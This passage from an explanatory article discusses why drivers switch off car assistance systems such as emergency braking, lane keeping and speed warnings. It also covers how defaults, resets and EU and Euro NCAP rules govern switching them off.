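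ETSC puts much of the blame on a lack of training. About 32% of the truck drivers had received no instruction, and another 45% had only had informal advice from colleagues. Training would help the 22% who found the technology hard to understand. But these drivers had no more training on emergency braking, and they left it on. Almost 80% of them already considered the systems useful, so most didn't need training to persuade them of that.

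Results from Denmark give some support to the case for better information. The motoring club there actively explains what the systems do, and Danish drivers trusted both systems more than drivers elsewhere, complained less about interventions and switched lane keeping off less often. However, MdynamiX also points to good roads, differences in the cars and greater openness to technology, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed.

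### Choosing the default and the way to change it

A designer has to decide whether a system is on by default, whether the car remembers the driver's choice, and how much effort it takes to change the setting.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the driver switches it on | Only willing drivers use it | Drivers who don't know about it get no protection |
| On, with the driver's setting remembered | Most drivers never change it | One bad day can switch it off for years |
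| On again at every start | Each decision to switch it off lasts for one journey | A driver with a lasting objection has to repeat it |
| On, with adjustable sensitivity | A driver can reduce the annoyance without losing all the protection | A late setting may be too late when she is distracted |
| On, with a separate way to silence the sound | The car can still brake or steer | The driver may miss a warning that would have helped |

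Resetting matters most when a driver switches a system off because of a passing irritation. Suppose 30% of drivers want lane departure warning off. If the car remembers their choice, the warning is off for 30% of driving. If the car turns it back on for each journey and they switch it off on half of their journeys, it is off for 15%. With an estimated benefit of 22% for a system that is always on, resetting would raise the benefit from about 15% to 19%.

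A driver who starts her car three times a day would have to switch the system off about 1,100 times a year to avoid it completely. If switching it off takes more presses, she will leave it on more often, but she will also look at a menu more often while the car is moving. A sensible design lets her switch the system off quickly without making it easy to do by accident.

### What the rules require

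The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019) made several systems compulsory. According to MdynamiX, these include speed assistance, drowsiness and distraction warnings, and detection of obstacles when reversing, and every car newly sold since July 2024 must also have lane keeping that can detect solid lines. The European Commission expects the regulation to prevent at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038.

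Under the regulation, drivers can switch off AEB and emergency lane keeping only one at a time, each through a sequence of actions. Both systems must come back on whenever the driver starts the car. The driver must also be able to silence the audible warnings easily, without losing any other function. This last rule is sensible because it lets a parent with a sleeping baby, for example, stop the beeping without turning off emergency braking.

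Euro NCAP sets a similar condition for points in its frontal collision tests. AEB and FCW must be on at the start of every journey, and drivers must not be able to switch them off with a single momentary push of a button. Holding the button down, pressing it twice or going through a menu would be acceptable. The warning must also have a "loud and clear" sound, which limits how pleasant carmakers can make it.

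Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines a journey as ending only when the driver has switched the car off and opened the door. A driver therefore keeps her settings if she switches the engine off at a level crossing and stays in her seat, but not if she switches it off and gets out to buy a newspaper.

The United States has gone further with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Its new standard prohibits any control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, with exceptions such as police vehicles.

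### Speed-limit warnings

Intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the limit, irritates drivers more than most compulsory systems. When a driver exceeds the limit, the EU lets carmakers choose whether the system responds with a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a gentle reduction in engine power. If they choose a sound, the car must first show a visual signal, then make the sound if the driver doesn't slow down. The driver can always exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator, and can switch the system off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

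Speeding, unlike crashing, is common, so a speed warning can be correct several times on one journey and still be unwelcome. A driver doing 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, in a line of cars at the same speed, may already know she is over the limit, in which case a more accurate system would annoy her just as much.

Other speed warnings are wrong. A camera can read a sign meant for lorries or a slip road, and a map can be out of date. Euro NCAP checks accuracy by driving at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, at least 10% of it at night. A car earns the points for distance if it shows the correct limit for more than 80% of the route. On a 2,000 km route, it could show the wrong limit for almost 400 km and still earn them.

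An incorrect limit causes a needless warning only if it is lower than the driver's speed, so the error rate for warnings may be well below 20%. But 400 km is a lot of driving. Accuracy is also worth only 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, which is a weak incentive given how many needless warnings poor accuracy could cause.

Euro NCAP requires less audible warning than many drivers get. To qualify for its speed information points, a car needs a visual warning that is on by default, such as a flashing speed-limit sign. Functions that go beyond the EU's requirements don't have to be on by default. A maker can therefore offer quieter or more ambitious speed assistance without imposing it on everyone.

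The greatest danger is that drivers irritated by speed warnings will also switch off systems that matter more in an emergency. If one button turned off the speed warning, lane keeping and AEB together, a driver who wanted only to stop the beeping would lose all three. Under EU rules, AEB and emergency lane keeping can only be switched off separately, which prevents this. That requirement probably protects more people than making the speed warning hard to silence.

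### Should switching off be difficult?

The case for making a system hard to turn off is strongest for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers can't predict which trip they will need it on, and someone who turned it off after one false activation months ago may have forgotten that it is off. AEB also benefits passengers, pedestrians and the people in the car ahead, who have no say in the driver's decision.

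But making AEB harder to switch off would prevent few additional crashes. If 93% of cars already have it on, forcing the other 7% to keep it on would increase the reduction in crashes from 50% to 54% at most. Some of those owners may have good reasons to switch it off, such as a damaged sensor that makes the car brake for nothing. A driver with that fault needs to be able to switch the system off without searching through three menus on a motorway, which would be dangerous.

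Many more people switch off lane systems, so making them harder to switch off could in principle save much more, but it would also force these systems on the drivers who resent them most. *Assistenzsysteme bei Fahrzeugen geliebt oder gehasst?* (2026), a survey of 500 Austrian drivers for the online car marketplace AutoScout24, found that two thirds wanted to decide for themselves whether their systems stayed on. Drivers who feel the car has taken this choice away may look for a way to disable the system permanently, and resetting it at each start would then achieve nothing.

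Making a system hard to switch off can also hide its faults from the maker. If half of a model's owners turn lane keeping off, the maker knows something is wrong. But if that takes six presses at every start, most owners will give up, and the maker's records will show a system that is nearly always on. The maker earns the same safety points either way. Complaints, lost customers and Euro NCAP's plan to take annoyance into account still give it some reason to improve, but these signals are slower and harder to interpret than the switch-off rate.

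Regulators could keep the reset and recover the lost information by requiring makers to report how often drivers switch off or silence each system, by model and type of road. MdynamiX recommends more open data on assistance systems. With these figures, a regulator could require makers to make a system hard to switch off if it rarely bothers drivers, and ask them to fix one that drivers routinely switch off.
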